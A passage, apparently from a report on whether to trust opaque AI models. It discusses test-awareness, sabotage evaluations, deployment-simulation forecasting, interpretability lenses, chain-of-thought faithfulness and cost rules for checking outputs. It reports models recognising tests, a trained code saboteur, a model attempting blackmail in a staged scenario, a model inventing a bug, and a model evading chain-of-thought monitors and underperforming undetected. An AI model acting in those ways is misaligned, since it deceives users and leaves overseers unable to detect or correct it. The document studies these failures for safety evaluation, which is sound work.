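Evidence that a model can do something harmful is therefore more reliable than evidence that it rarely does. Claims of rarity are weakest for deception and other behaviour that a model could suppress when it detects a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues treat a claim as weakened until someone can estimate how much the model's behaviour differs between tests and use. They apply this to SWE-bench Verified scores as evidence of everyday coding ability. They think the destructive-coding result could be reversed, but only repeating the test under realistic conditions could show whether it is.

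The paper offers a method for auditing such claims but no new measurements. The method also depends on a description of ordinary use. If the developer alone writes that description, it can choose one that makes the model look good.

### Making test scenarios realistic

A model would have no way to recognise a test that looked exactly like ordinary work. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tried to build such tests to find out whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. A second model simulated the human user and the results of the first model's actions, in a setting modelled on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

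According to Souly and colleagues, a model may infer that it is being tested from the environment, such as an implausible user or a fake-looking file, or from the task itself. To check the environment, they took tasks from AISI's own use of Claude Code and ran them through the simulation. They then showed three Claude models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which came from a test. The best of the three, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the simulated environment was almost indistinguishable from the real one on ordinary tasks.

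The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognise as tests. The models often described the situations as more sensitive and higher-stakes than everyday coding. Unprompted, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers could not see its reasoning, so this is weak evidence that it did not recognise the scenarios as tests.

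Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested. An automated grader flagged some cases, but people reviewed a sample of them and found only false alarms. This is some evidence that the models do not readily sabotage research, but it does not rule out that a model would do so only when confident that nobody will catch it.

Making a test's setting more realistic may never remove the clues in the task itself that it is a test, because a chance to sabotage safety research is rare in ordinary work. Souly and colleagues argue that such clues need not invalidate a test, because a model that met the same opportunity in real work might also suspect a test and would then behave as it had in the simulation. This argument is sound as long as the real situation contains the same clues and no extra detail that the model can use to tell it from the simulation.

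### Forecasting behaviour from past conversations

Another approach is to test the new model on conversations that real people have already had. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with a model already in use and cut each one off after a user's message.
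2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. Automated graders with fixed instructions count each kind of misbehaviour. Its rate in the simulated replies is the forecast for real use.
5. After release, the same graders count misbehaviour in real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

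Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including help with violent crime, encouragement of emotional dependence and false claims about what the model had done.

The simulated conversations gave GPT-5.2 far fewer clues that it was being tested than ordinary tests did. When researchers asked a separate copy of the model to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each group of ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real conversations. Without being asked to identify tests, GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in tests of alignment (whether a model follows its developers' intentions), compared with 0.018% of real conversations. For the simulated conversations, every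 measure of recognition was within a factor of 2.6 of its value in real conversations.

The simulation was good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common, and better than the deliberately difficult prompts in OpenAI's usual safety tests. In 13 cases, both methods applied and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%).

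The advantage is less certain than those percentages suggest. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concern extremist content, where no model gave an unsafe answer to any of the prompts, so the prompts predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without those three cases, the difficult prompts would be right in 7 of 10 cases, and the method they were compared with in 9 of 10. Also, nine of the original 13 cases come from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which the researchers analysed after release.

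Predicting the actual rates proved harder. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from nearly exact to badly wrong, as these five categories show:

| Incidents per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
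| Stating as fact what its own reasoning contradicts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best in the first row, where false claims about tools more than tripled and the simulation forecast almost the whole increase. The largest error is in the last row, where the rate was about 21 times higher than the forecast. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have given a closer estimate.

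Across all 20 categories, the simulation did not beat that simple assumption. It was more accurate in 11, but its average score was slightly worse, and there was no statistical evidence of an overall gain (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Nobody knows before release which rates will change that much, so developers cannot simply use the simulation for those categories and the old rates for the rest.

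Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between predicted and actual rates across three releases. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are about 100 times as common as others and their order changes little from one model to the next. The published rates for GPT-5.2 alone have a correlation of about 0.87 with those for GPT-5.4.

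The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It revised them on 20 April, after the release, because it had made the simulation more realistic. According to the paper, nobody on the team looked at the actual rates until the next day. The revised forecasts were therefore blind, but they came too late for OpenAI to use when deciding whether to release the model. The team later corrected two errors in its comparison figures, and both corrections made the simulation look worse relative to its rivals.

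The largest errors came mainly from the simulated environment rather than changes in what users asked. Even when the team ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from the period when it was in use, the simulation did not reproduce the real rates. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed from the live system, a problem they say they have since fixed. They estimate that a perfect environment would have cut the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. Tools are harder to simulate, because an assistant's next step may depend on files and websites as they were at that moment. When the team's simulations of coding work by OpenAI staff had access to the original code and past tool results, they became realistic enough that another model did no better than chance at telling them from real sessions.

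Even a perfect simulation of past conversations would miss some dangers. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. Users may also bring different requests to a more capable model, as with OpenAI's replayed coding tasks. The study excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so its rates may not apply to them. The automated graders, which were also OpenAI models, can make mistakes.

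OpenAI studied its own models using private conversations and its own graders, so outsiders cannot rerun the full study. Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could use a similar method with public data from WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new replies to 100,000 of these conversations. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

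Outside researchers usually cannot see a model's full reasoning, which the graders used to detect deception and similar problems. Without it, the average error for those problems rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, although the difference was not statistically significant. WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT, so it may be a poorer guide to how people use other companies' models. Outsiders with early access to a model could make forecasts from public chats, but they could check the forecasts only if the developer published the rates it found in real use.

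## What opacity hides and what explanations add

Tests and forecasts from past conversations describe how a model handled particular requests. They give little reason to expect it to handle new kinds of requests the same way. Someone who could see how the model arrives at its answers might have such a reason, so opacity matters most where little testing has been done.

### A reason to expect good behaviour in untested cases

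Suppose the drug chatbot must handle 1,000 drugs. These form 499,500 pairs, so a test of 300 questions, each about a different pair, covers 0.06% of them. Suppose also that two versions of the chatbot answer all 300 correctly. Version A works out what each drug does in the body and combines the effects, so it warns against any two drugs that both slow clotting. Version B repeats warnings about particular pairs from its training text. If all 300 pairs are well known, the results won't show which version is which. On pairs nobody has written about, A will probably still be right and B will be guessing. An engineer who knew which version she had would know far more about how it performs on the other 499,200 pairs than she could learn from the test.

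An engineer who inspects how a chatbot judges drug pairs can draw conclusions about untested pairs only if she has described its method correctly, nothing else often changes the answer, and the chatbot uses the same method on those pairs. It might combine the effects of common drugs but rely on word associations for rare ones, and an engineer who had watched it handle only common drugs wouldn't know. Inspection also uses particular inputs, so her conclusions still depend on the choice of test cases, though less than they would without inspection.

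It is easier to find a reason to distrust a model than a reason to trust it. If engineers discover that a model for reading chest scans relies on a hospital's label in the corner of the image, they can reject it however well it scored. Konrad and colleagues, who oppose making explanation a condition of use, accept that inspection can distinguish real competence from reliance on accidental patterns, reveal failures that benchmarks miss and help testers design better tests.

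### What interpretability recovers from current models

Interpretability research tries to find out what goes on inside a model and how that produces its behaviour. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of layers. The last layer gives a score to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Engineers with access to the model can read all of these numbers but mostly don't know what they mean.

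In July 2026 a team at Anthropic published a method for translating some of them into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. It works in four steps:

1. Take the model's internal state *h* at one layer, and measure how a small change in it would alter the final layer, both at that point in the text and at later points. The table of these sensitivities is called a Jacobian.
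2. Average the Jacobians over many positions in 1,000 ordinary texts. The average, *J*, keeps the effects that hold across contexts and drops those peculiar to one text.
3. Multiply *h* by *J*, and pass the result through the model's own final step, *W*, which converts a state into a score for each token:

   lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J h*))

Here "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The next step is to read off the highest-scoring words. On average across contexts, the state makes the model more likely to write these words, now or later, even if it never writes them in this conversation.

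The researchers then tested whether the words shown by the lens take part in the model's reasoning or only accompany it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to those for China. These interventions are much stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed the effect.

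The lens has also revealed things that a model's output did not. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the model failed to find a bug in some code and resorted to inventing one. The word "fake" appeared in the lens before the model had written anything about deception. The most relevant result for untested cases comes from a model that researchers had trained to write sabotaged code. On ordinary coding requests, where its output looked unremarkable, the lens showed "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of its response. An inspector could have found this warning sign without a test that provoked the sabotage. However, the researchers already knew that this model had a hidden aim, and an auditor of a new model would not know whether it had one.

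The lens also picks up signs that a model recognizes it is being tested. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed these signs in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs of a staged scenario (about 7%), compared with none before. By the rule of three, 180 runs without an attempt would have put the upper bound on the blackmail rate at about 1.7%, well below the altered model's rate.

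Inspection can sometimes find a cause of good behaviour as well. The team trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on its principles when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. They then gave it 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug, and asked for a progress report without asking it to reflect. The training lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 (open admission) to 1 (presenting the invention as real). When the researchers removed 176 internal patterns linked to words such as "ethical" and "honestly", the score rose back to 0.22, so the patterns accounted for most of the improvement on that test. On a second test of deception, removing similar patterns undid only part of the gain. Knowing what makes a model honest in one setting gives some reason to expect honesty in similar ones, but the team does not yet know how widely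 the effects of this training extend.

According to Anthropic, the representations the lens reads make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and well-practised skills can bypass them. When researchers replaced the representation the lens reads as "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model misnamed the language of a passage but continued it in fluent Spanish. A bad habit that training had reinforced often enough might bypass the lens in the same way. The lens can name only concepts that have a single token, and it doesn't show how they relate, so a list containing "patient" and "harm" doesn't show whether the model is trying to prevent harm or cause it. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, who have not measured how often this happens. Gurnee and colleagues recommend using the lens to flag transcripts for people to review, but do not claim it is sufficient for monitoring.

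Neel Nanda, who leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reached a similar judgement in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). His team reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, so the evidence for them doesn't come only from Anthropic or only from Claude. He expects the lens to be useful for suggesting what to investigate, but also to miss important things and raise many false alarms. He adds that hardly any existing interpretability method can be relied on to help with any given investigation. For now, inspectors can find some reasons for distrust, but they can't use a clean readout to put an upper limit on the failure rate, because nobody knows how often the lens misses problems.

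### How faithfully written reasoning reflects what drives an answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering. This text, called a chain of thought, is far easier to read than the model's internal activity, and developers use automated monitors to search it for signs of misbehaviour. The text is a reliable guide for readers and monitors only if it is faithful, meaning that it mentions what actually determined the answer.

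Researchers can use hints to test whether a model's explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what influenced the answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an earlier experiment of this kind. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful explanations were longer than the faithful ones, so length is not evidence of faithfulness. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones.

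If the woman with the headache mentions that a friend takes the same two drugs without trouble, the chatbot might approve the combination because of that remark and then write three paragraphs of pharmacology that never mention it. Models also misdescribe how they do simpler tasks. Dehaene and colleagues cite earlier work at Anthropic in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with the method it had used.

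Hint experiments may make written reasoning look less useful than it is. A hint gives the answer away, so the model needs no reasoning to follow it. A plan with many steps does require reasoning, and a model can do only a limited amount of processing before it writes each token. Anthropic notes that a model can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results. METR argued in a 2025 post, *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*, that monitors can still learn a lot from the text. Written reasoning is therefore probably better evidence about long, difficult tasks than about quick answers.

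That advantage lasts only while models reason in text people can follow. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as calling the change a "substantial decrease".

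These results mostly show what Astra can do when told to hide, and they provide little evidence of how often it would hide unprompted. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra conceals messages inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in its tests. A model can behave better and also be harder to check, but a fall in monitorability weakens any evidence of better behaviour that comes from monitors reading the chain of thought.

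Future models may write down less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, an architecture that passes data through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more processing before it writes anything. The safety experts in the article were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. OpenAI says it wants to keep chains of thought monitorable, but that developers also need auditing methods that don't depend on them.

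### Hazards detected inside a model but missing from its answers

A model may not act on the right information even if inspectors can find it inside the model. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 short descriptions of patients. Doctors had judged that 144 of them involved a hazard, such as an overdose or a dangerous drug combination. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from 2024, assessed each case and flagged 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%.

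Basu and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier that predicts from the model's internal numbers whether a case is hazardous. The probe's AUROC was 98.2%, meaning it had a 98.2% chance of scoring a randomly chosen hazardous case above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would score 50%. The researchers subtracted 45.1 from 98.2 and described a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. Konrad and colleagues cite this figure as evidence that understanding a model may not lead to action.

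The gap is probably much smaller than 53 points, and its exact size has little meaning. AUROC measures how well a score ranks cases, while the 45% is the share of hazards the model caught in its answers. A model could rank every case perfectly and still flag too few if its threshold for giving a warning is too high. The 45% was also too low because the researchers' software counted a warning only if it contained certain keywords. With a better version of the software, the measured share rose to 72.9%, which reduces the gap to about 25 points.

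The probe's score of 98.2% may also be inflated. Doctors invented half of the cases, and the other half were real messages from patients on Medicaid, an American public health insurance scheme. Of the 144 hazards, 132 were in the invented half, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were in the real half. A probe that only told invented cases from real messages would therefore have an AUROC of about 83% without recognising any hazards. Researchers would have to test the probe separately on each half to find out how much of its score reflects medical content.

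The more original part of the study is its attempt to correct the errors. The researchers tried four ways of intervening in a model's internal activity while it answered, three on Qwen and one on Steerling-8B, a model designed to reason through concepts that people can name. The table gives the best result for each targeted method, except in the first row, which shows the setting the paper treats as its main result.

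| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct warnings lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing named concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Amplifying features that a second network had linked to hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shifting the internal state at one layer towards that of correctly flagged cases | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding a direction that separates correct warnings from misses | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

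Changing named concepts did no better than changing random ones. The second method had identified 3,695 features associated with hazards, but amplifying the top 20 changed none of the model's judgements. The last method worked best but still left 76% of the misses uncorrected. That result may be optimistic, because Basu and colleagues calculated the direction from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it. If the better software is right, the crude keyword count also mislabelled at least 40 of Qwen's 79 supposed misses.

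These results come from two small models and one task, and the second network learned its features from only the same 400 cases. They don't show that larger models or better tools would fail in the same way. For the two versions of the drug chatbot, they do support the warning that finding information about clotting inside the model doesn't show that the model uses it in its answers. Anthropic's experiments with "spider" and "ant" are more convincing because they changed the answer. A probe could still be useful without steering, and the researchers suggest running one as a separate alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person.

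### Whether opacity by itself justifies distrust

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*, argued that people should not use an opaque model for high-stakes decisions when an understandable one would do. She objected to building an opaque model and then adding a separate explanation. Such an explanation must sometimes be wrong, because if it matched the model in every case, people could use the explanation and discard the model. A user who knows that the explanation matches the model 90% of the time still doesn't know whether it matches in their own case.

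Rudin also argued that people don't generally have to give up accuracy to get a model they can understand. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A few rules based on age, sex and criminal history predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS did. Anyone can check such rules, dispute them and notice when a clerk has entered the wrong number of convictions.

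The argument is strong for decisions based on tables of meaningful facts, such as bail, credit and some medical risk scores. It gives less guidance on chatbots, because nobody has written a short list of rules that can answer open-ended questions about subjects such as drug interactions. Developers have tried to build larger models that are interpretable by design, such as Steerling-8B, which passes its processing through 33,732 named medical concepts. Basu and colleagues found that 99.92% of the concept activations were close to zero and that the concepts contributed almost nothing to the answers. Most of the information seems to have passed through other parts of the model. A design that looks interpretable therefore needs the same checks as an explanation added later.

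London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, used examples from medicine to answer demands that AI systems be explainable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Medicine relies on such treatments because studies show that they help. Theories about mechanisms have sometimes led doctors to adopt treatments that did not work. London concluded that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful evidence of accuracy matters more than an explanation, and that insisting on explanations could deprive patients of a more accurate system.

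Rudin and London agree that a plausible explanation of an opaque model is no substitute for evidence that it works. If a model has good outcome data but nobody understands it, London would use it for the task it was validated on, whereas Rudin would first look for an understandable model that performs as well. Their positions conflict only when no such model exists.

Aspirin is a weaker precedent for trusting opaque AI than it first appears. Its chemical make-up does not change, so evidence about its effects accumulates, whereas a chatbot's record largely starts again whenever the developer changes the model. Aspirin also has a long record in ordinary patients, while a new model has only its test results. London's argument therefore supports relying on opaque systems with a good record, but gives little support to relying on newly released ones.

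Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argued that critics often hold algorithms to a higher standard than people. Judges and doctors give reasons for their decisions, but nobody inspects the brain processes behind them, and the reasons may be partly constructed afterwards. Dehaene and colleagues likewise note well-documented situations in which people invent false explanations for their own actions. A rule that disqualified decision-makers for giving unfaithful explanations would therefore disqualify people too.

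Konrad and colleagues accept that evidence about a model's workings is relevant to its use, but reject the view that such evidence should decide whether anyone may use it, which they call the "open-box fallacy". They argue that explanation is unnecessary where people can check outputs independently. They also consider it insufficient, because a model that everyone understands can still be used for the wrong task, with nobody watching for failures and no way for the people it harms to complain. They propose authorising each use according to a six-part standard, with inspection as one source of evidence.

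In *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, Kelly (2026) similarly argues that explanations that fit clinical reasoning encourage doctors to try a system, but that evidence that it works on the relevant patients should decide whether a hospital adopts it. The paper is an opinion piece rather than an experiment, but the distinction is sensible because an explanation can persuade a doctor to try a system without showing that it works.

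Opacity by itself is therefore a weak reason for distrust. It removes one of the two grounds for warranted trust and leaves only the record of results. People can reasonably rely on a system they don't understand if that record is long and relevant. But the record is usually short at release, and the lack of understanding then strengthens the case for caution.

### How far the comparison with human experts holds

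Konrad and colleagues point out that a hospital doesn't need to know how a surgeon's mind works before it lets her operate. It relies on evidence that she is competent in a defined role, on records of her results, and on the power to sue her or withdraw her licence. They are comparing institutions, not claiming that a model resembles a surgeon. But these institutions developed around people, and some of their safeguards work less well for software.

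A second opinion adds little when it comes from another copy of the same model. Suppose a model and each of two doctors misread 1 in 20 scans of a certain kind. If the doctors' errors were independent, both would misread the same scan 1 time in 400. The true rate is higher because real doctors share some training and find some of the same scans hard. But a second copy of the model will usually repeat the first copy's mistake, so both copies will misread close to 1 scan in 20.

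Because identical copies of a model share the same weaknesses, a mistaken approval can also harm more people. A medical board that wrongly licenses one surgeon in 100 endangers that surgeon's patients, whereas a regulator that wrongly approves the one model used across a national health service endangers every patient whose case involves the model's weakness. This is a good reason to demand more evidence for a widely used model than for any single practitioner. Identical copies also make testing and correction easier. Results from one copy apply to all others of the same version, so a regulator can test a model much more than a board could test each surgeon, and the developer can correct an error everywhere at once.

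Professional exams pose another problem because they cover only part of the job. Examiners can assume that a pharmacist who can explain how blood thinners work can also read a label, count tablets and notice that the patient is a child. A model might pass the exam and still fail at these tasks. Konrad and colleagues cite work by Fu and colleagues, who found that models could recognise the letters in a word but not reliably count them, especially when a letter repeated. Newer models may well have overcome that weakness, but their unequal scores on related laboratory questions, like those of Astra, suggest that the general problem remains. A pass in pharmacology is evidence that a model can answer pharmacology questions, and regulators would need to test separately the simple skills that examiners assume in people.

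These differences weaken the claim that people should trust a model on the same evidence they would accept for an expert, but they don't show that people must understand a model before using it. Independent checks, tests of basic skills and close monitoring address shared errors and uneven ability more directly than an explanation of the model would.

### Whether explanations help users tell right answers from wrong ones

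Most users will never see the inside of a model, only the explanations a product gives them, such as highlighted words, a coloured map over an image or a paragraph of reasons. To improve calibration, an explanation has to make people accept right answers more often, wrong answers less often, or both. An explanation that makes people accept right and wrong answers alike more often raises trust without making it more accurate.

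Suppose users accept 80% of a system's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, and an explanation raises these figures to 90% and 60%. The gap is still 30 points, so users are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Yet their decisions may improve if the system is more accurate than they are, simply because they follow it more often. Researchers who measure only the quality of decisions could mistake this improvement for better judgement.

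In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) used an AI system about as accurate as the participants, so that following it blindly would bring little benefit. Online workers judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw only the system's suggestion and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. The system's help improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations brought no significant further gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's suggestion whether it was right or wrong.

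*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment that found the same problem with chatbots. When 308 people answered factual questions with a chatbot's help, explanations increased their reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. They relied less on incorrect answers when the chatbot gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, since both gave them something to check. Developers may worsen the problem by training models on people's approval. Konrad and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which such training could make wrong answers to difficult questions and programming tasks more convincing to the people who judged them.

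Instead of explaining each answer, a developer could warn people about a system's weaknesses before they use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 adults in the United Kingdom, in a sample balanced by sex, age and region. Each participant judged 15 predictions about whether a mark on the skin was a melanoma. All of them saw the same kind of display, which contained the image, a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was likely to be, and a map of the areas that had influenced the model. Before starting, they received one of five introductions:

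- no example predictions
- two examples in which the system was confident
- two examples in which it was unsure
- one example of each
- one example of each, plus a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction

The researchers measured calibration as the distance between a participant's ratings and the system's actual performance, using six measures of performance. Only the introduction with the warning made a reliable difference to ratings of individual predictions, and its effect varied by measure. Compared with the group that saw no examples, it made a significant difference to trust ratings on three of the six. It made no difference to answers on a general trust questionnaire once the researchers allowed for how trusting people already were. On average, the five introductions explained 3.2% of the variation in how well people's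 trust in the predictions was calibrated.

The set of 15 cases a participant saw explained 30.6% of the variation in calibration. Ventura and colleagues infer that people noticed how good the predictions were, but much of the effect may come from how calibration is calculated. If everyone gave a trust rating of 70, those who saw a set with 70% accuracy would look perfectly calibrated, and those who saw one with 50% accuracy would be 20 points off. The average rating was 70, and the set of cases explained only 6.4% of the variation in the ratings themselves, so participants probably noticed much less than the 30.6% suggests.

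The researchers also found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases. This is unsurprising, since participants didn't know which predictions were correct and so had little to learn from seeing more of them. The study also asked for ratings instead of decisions, and every participant saw the explanatory display, so the results cannot show whether the display helped.

Explanations seem to work better when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which 731 people used a simulated AI system to find the way out of a maze. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking the route much less work than solving it. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more for correct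 ones. For the woman with the headache, a link to the warning on the official ibuprofen leaflet would be more useful than a fluent explanation of clotting, because she can read the warning in a minute but can't check the pharmacology.

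## When low trust is the right response

A link to the ibuprofen leaflet helps because it makes the answer easy to check. Whether even an easy check is worthwhile depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong and how much harm a wrong answer would do. A person deciding how far to depend on a system can usually act on its output unchecked, check the output first, or use the existing alternative, such as asking a pharmacist. Low trust is the right response when checking or using the alternative has the lowest expected loss, meaning the lowest average total of harm and effort over many such decisions.

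### A rule for a particular use

Let *p* be the probability that an output is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong output, and *c* the cost of checking one output. Acting unchecked costs *pL* on average. If the check is perfect and correcting an error costs almost nothing, checking first costs *c*. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

*pL* > *c*

or, equivalently, when *p* is greater than *c*/*L*.

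A hypothetical company uses an AI system to prepare payments to its suppliers. A wrong payment costs the company $10,000, and having a clerk check a payment against its invoice costs $20. The cost of a check divided by the loss from a wrong payment (*c*/*L*) is 0.2%, so the company should check payments if it thinks more than 1 in 500 are wrong.

The company doesn't know the failure rate, only that the system made no mistakes in testing. After 300 trials without a mistake, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. At that rate, an unchecked payment has an expected loss of $100, so the $20 check is worth its cost. After 3,000 trials without a mistake, the bound is 0.1% and the expected loss is $10, so the check is no longer worth its cost.

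The upper bound is a cautious figure, and the company could use an average estimate instead. If it starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, the chance that the next output is wrong after *n* clean trials is 1/(*n* + 2). The two estimates give different answers for some records:

| Clean trials | Expected loss per payment, cautious estimate (3/*n*) | Expected loss per payment, average estimate (1/(*n* + 2)) | Is a $20 check worthwhile? |
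|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $1,000 | $313 | Yes |
| 300 | $100 | $33 | Yes |
| 1,000 | $30 | $10 | Only on the cautious estimate |
| 3,000 | $10 | $3 | No |

The company can stop checking after 1,500 clean trials if it uses the cautious estimate, or after about 500 if it uses the average one. Between those numbers, two companies with the same evidence and costs can reasonably disagree about whether to keep checking. The average estimate gives the lowest expected cost, so it suits a company that can absorb occasional losses, while the cautious estimate suits one that a run of losses would ruin. Neither estimate depends only on the test record. With no trials, for example, the average estimate is a failure rate of 50%, which is far too high for a system that closely resembles others with good records.

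Thin testing alone can justify lower trust in a system that has never failed. A system with 300 clean trials may be as reliable as one with 3,000, but a company using both should check only the first. Checking it doesn't imply that it is bad. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish distrust, which involves a belief that a system may let its user down, from the absence of trust, which is a lack of belief. A short test record mostly justifies the absence of trust.

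The low trust may also be temporary, because each payment that the clerk checks adds a trial to the record. On the cautious estimate, the company could stop checking after another 1,200 payments without an error, and those checks would cost $24,000. If the company refused to use the system at all, it would learn nothing more about the system.

### When the check is imperfect

Real checks miss errors. If the clerk catches only 60% of wrong payments, checking costs $20 and still leaves 40% of the expected loss. Whether that is acceptable depends on the alternative. Suppose that, before the company bought the system, an employee prepared each payment by hand for $40 and got 1 in 1,000 wrong. Her errors cost $10 a payment on average, so the alternative costs $50. After 300 clean trials, the options compare as follows:

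| Option | Cost per payment, cautious estimate | Cost per payment, average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Use the system unchecked | $100 | $33 |
| Use it with a perfect check | $20 | $20 |
| Use it with a check that catches 60% of errors | $60 | $33 |
| Prepare payments by hand | $50 | $50 |

These figures leave out the cost of redoing payments that fail the check, which is at most 50 cents a payment. The perfect check is the best option on either estimate. With the weaker check, a cautious company should go back to preparing payments by hand. A company that uses the average estimate should keep the system, and it makes almost no difference whether the clerk checks.

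A perfect check is the cheapest option for any failure rate between 0.2% and 60%. The weaker check is cheapest only between about 0.3% and 0.7%. Using the system unchecked costs less below that range, and preparing payments by hand costs less above it. A check that catches fewer than about 40% of errors is never the cheapest option at these prices. False alarms narrow the range further. If the clerk also rejects one correct payment in ten, redoing those payments by hand adds about $5 to the average cost.

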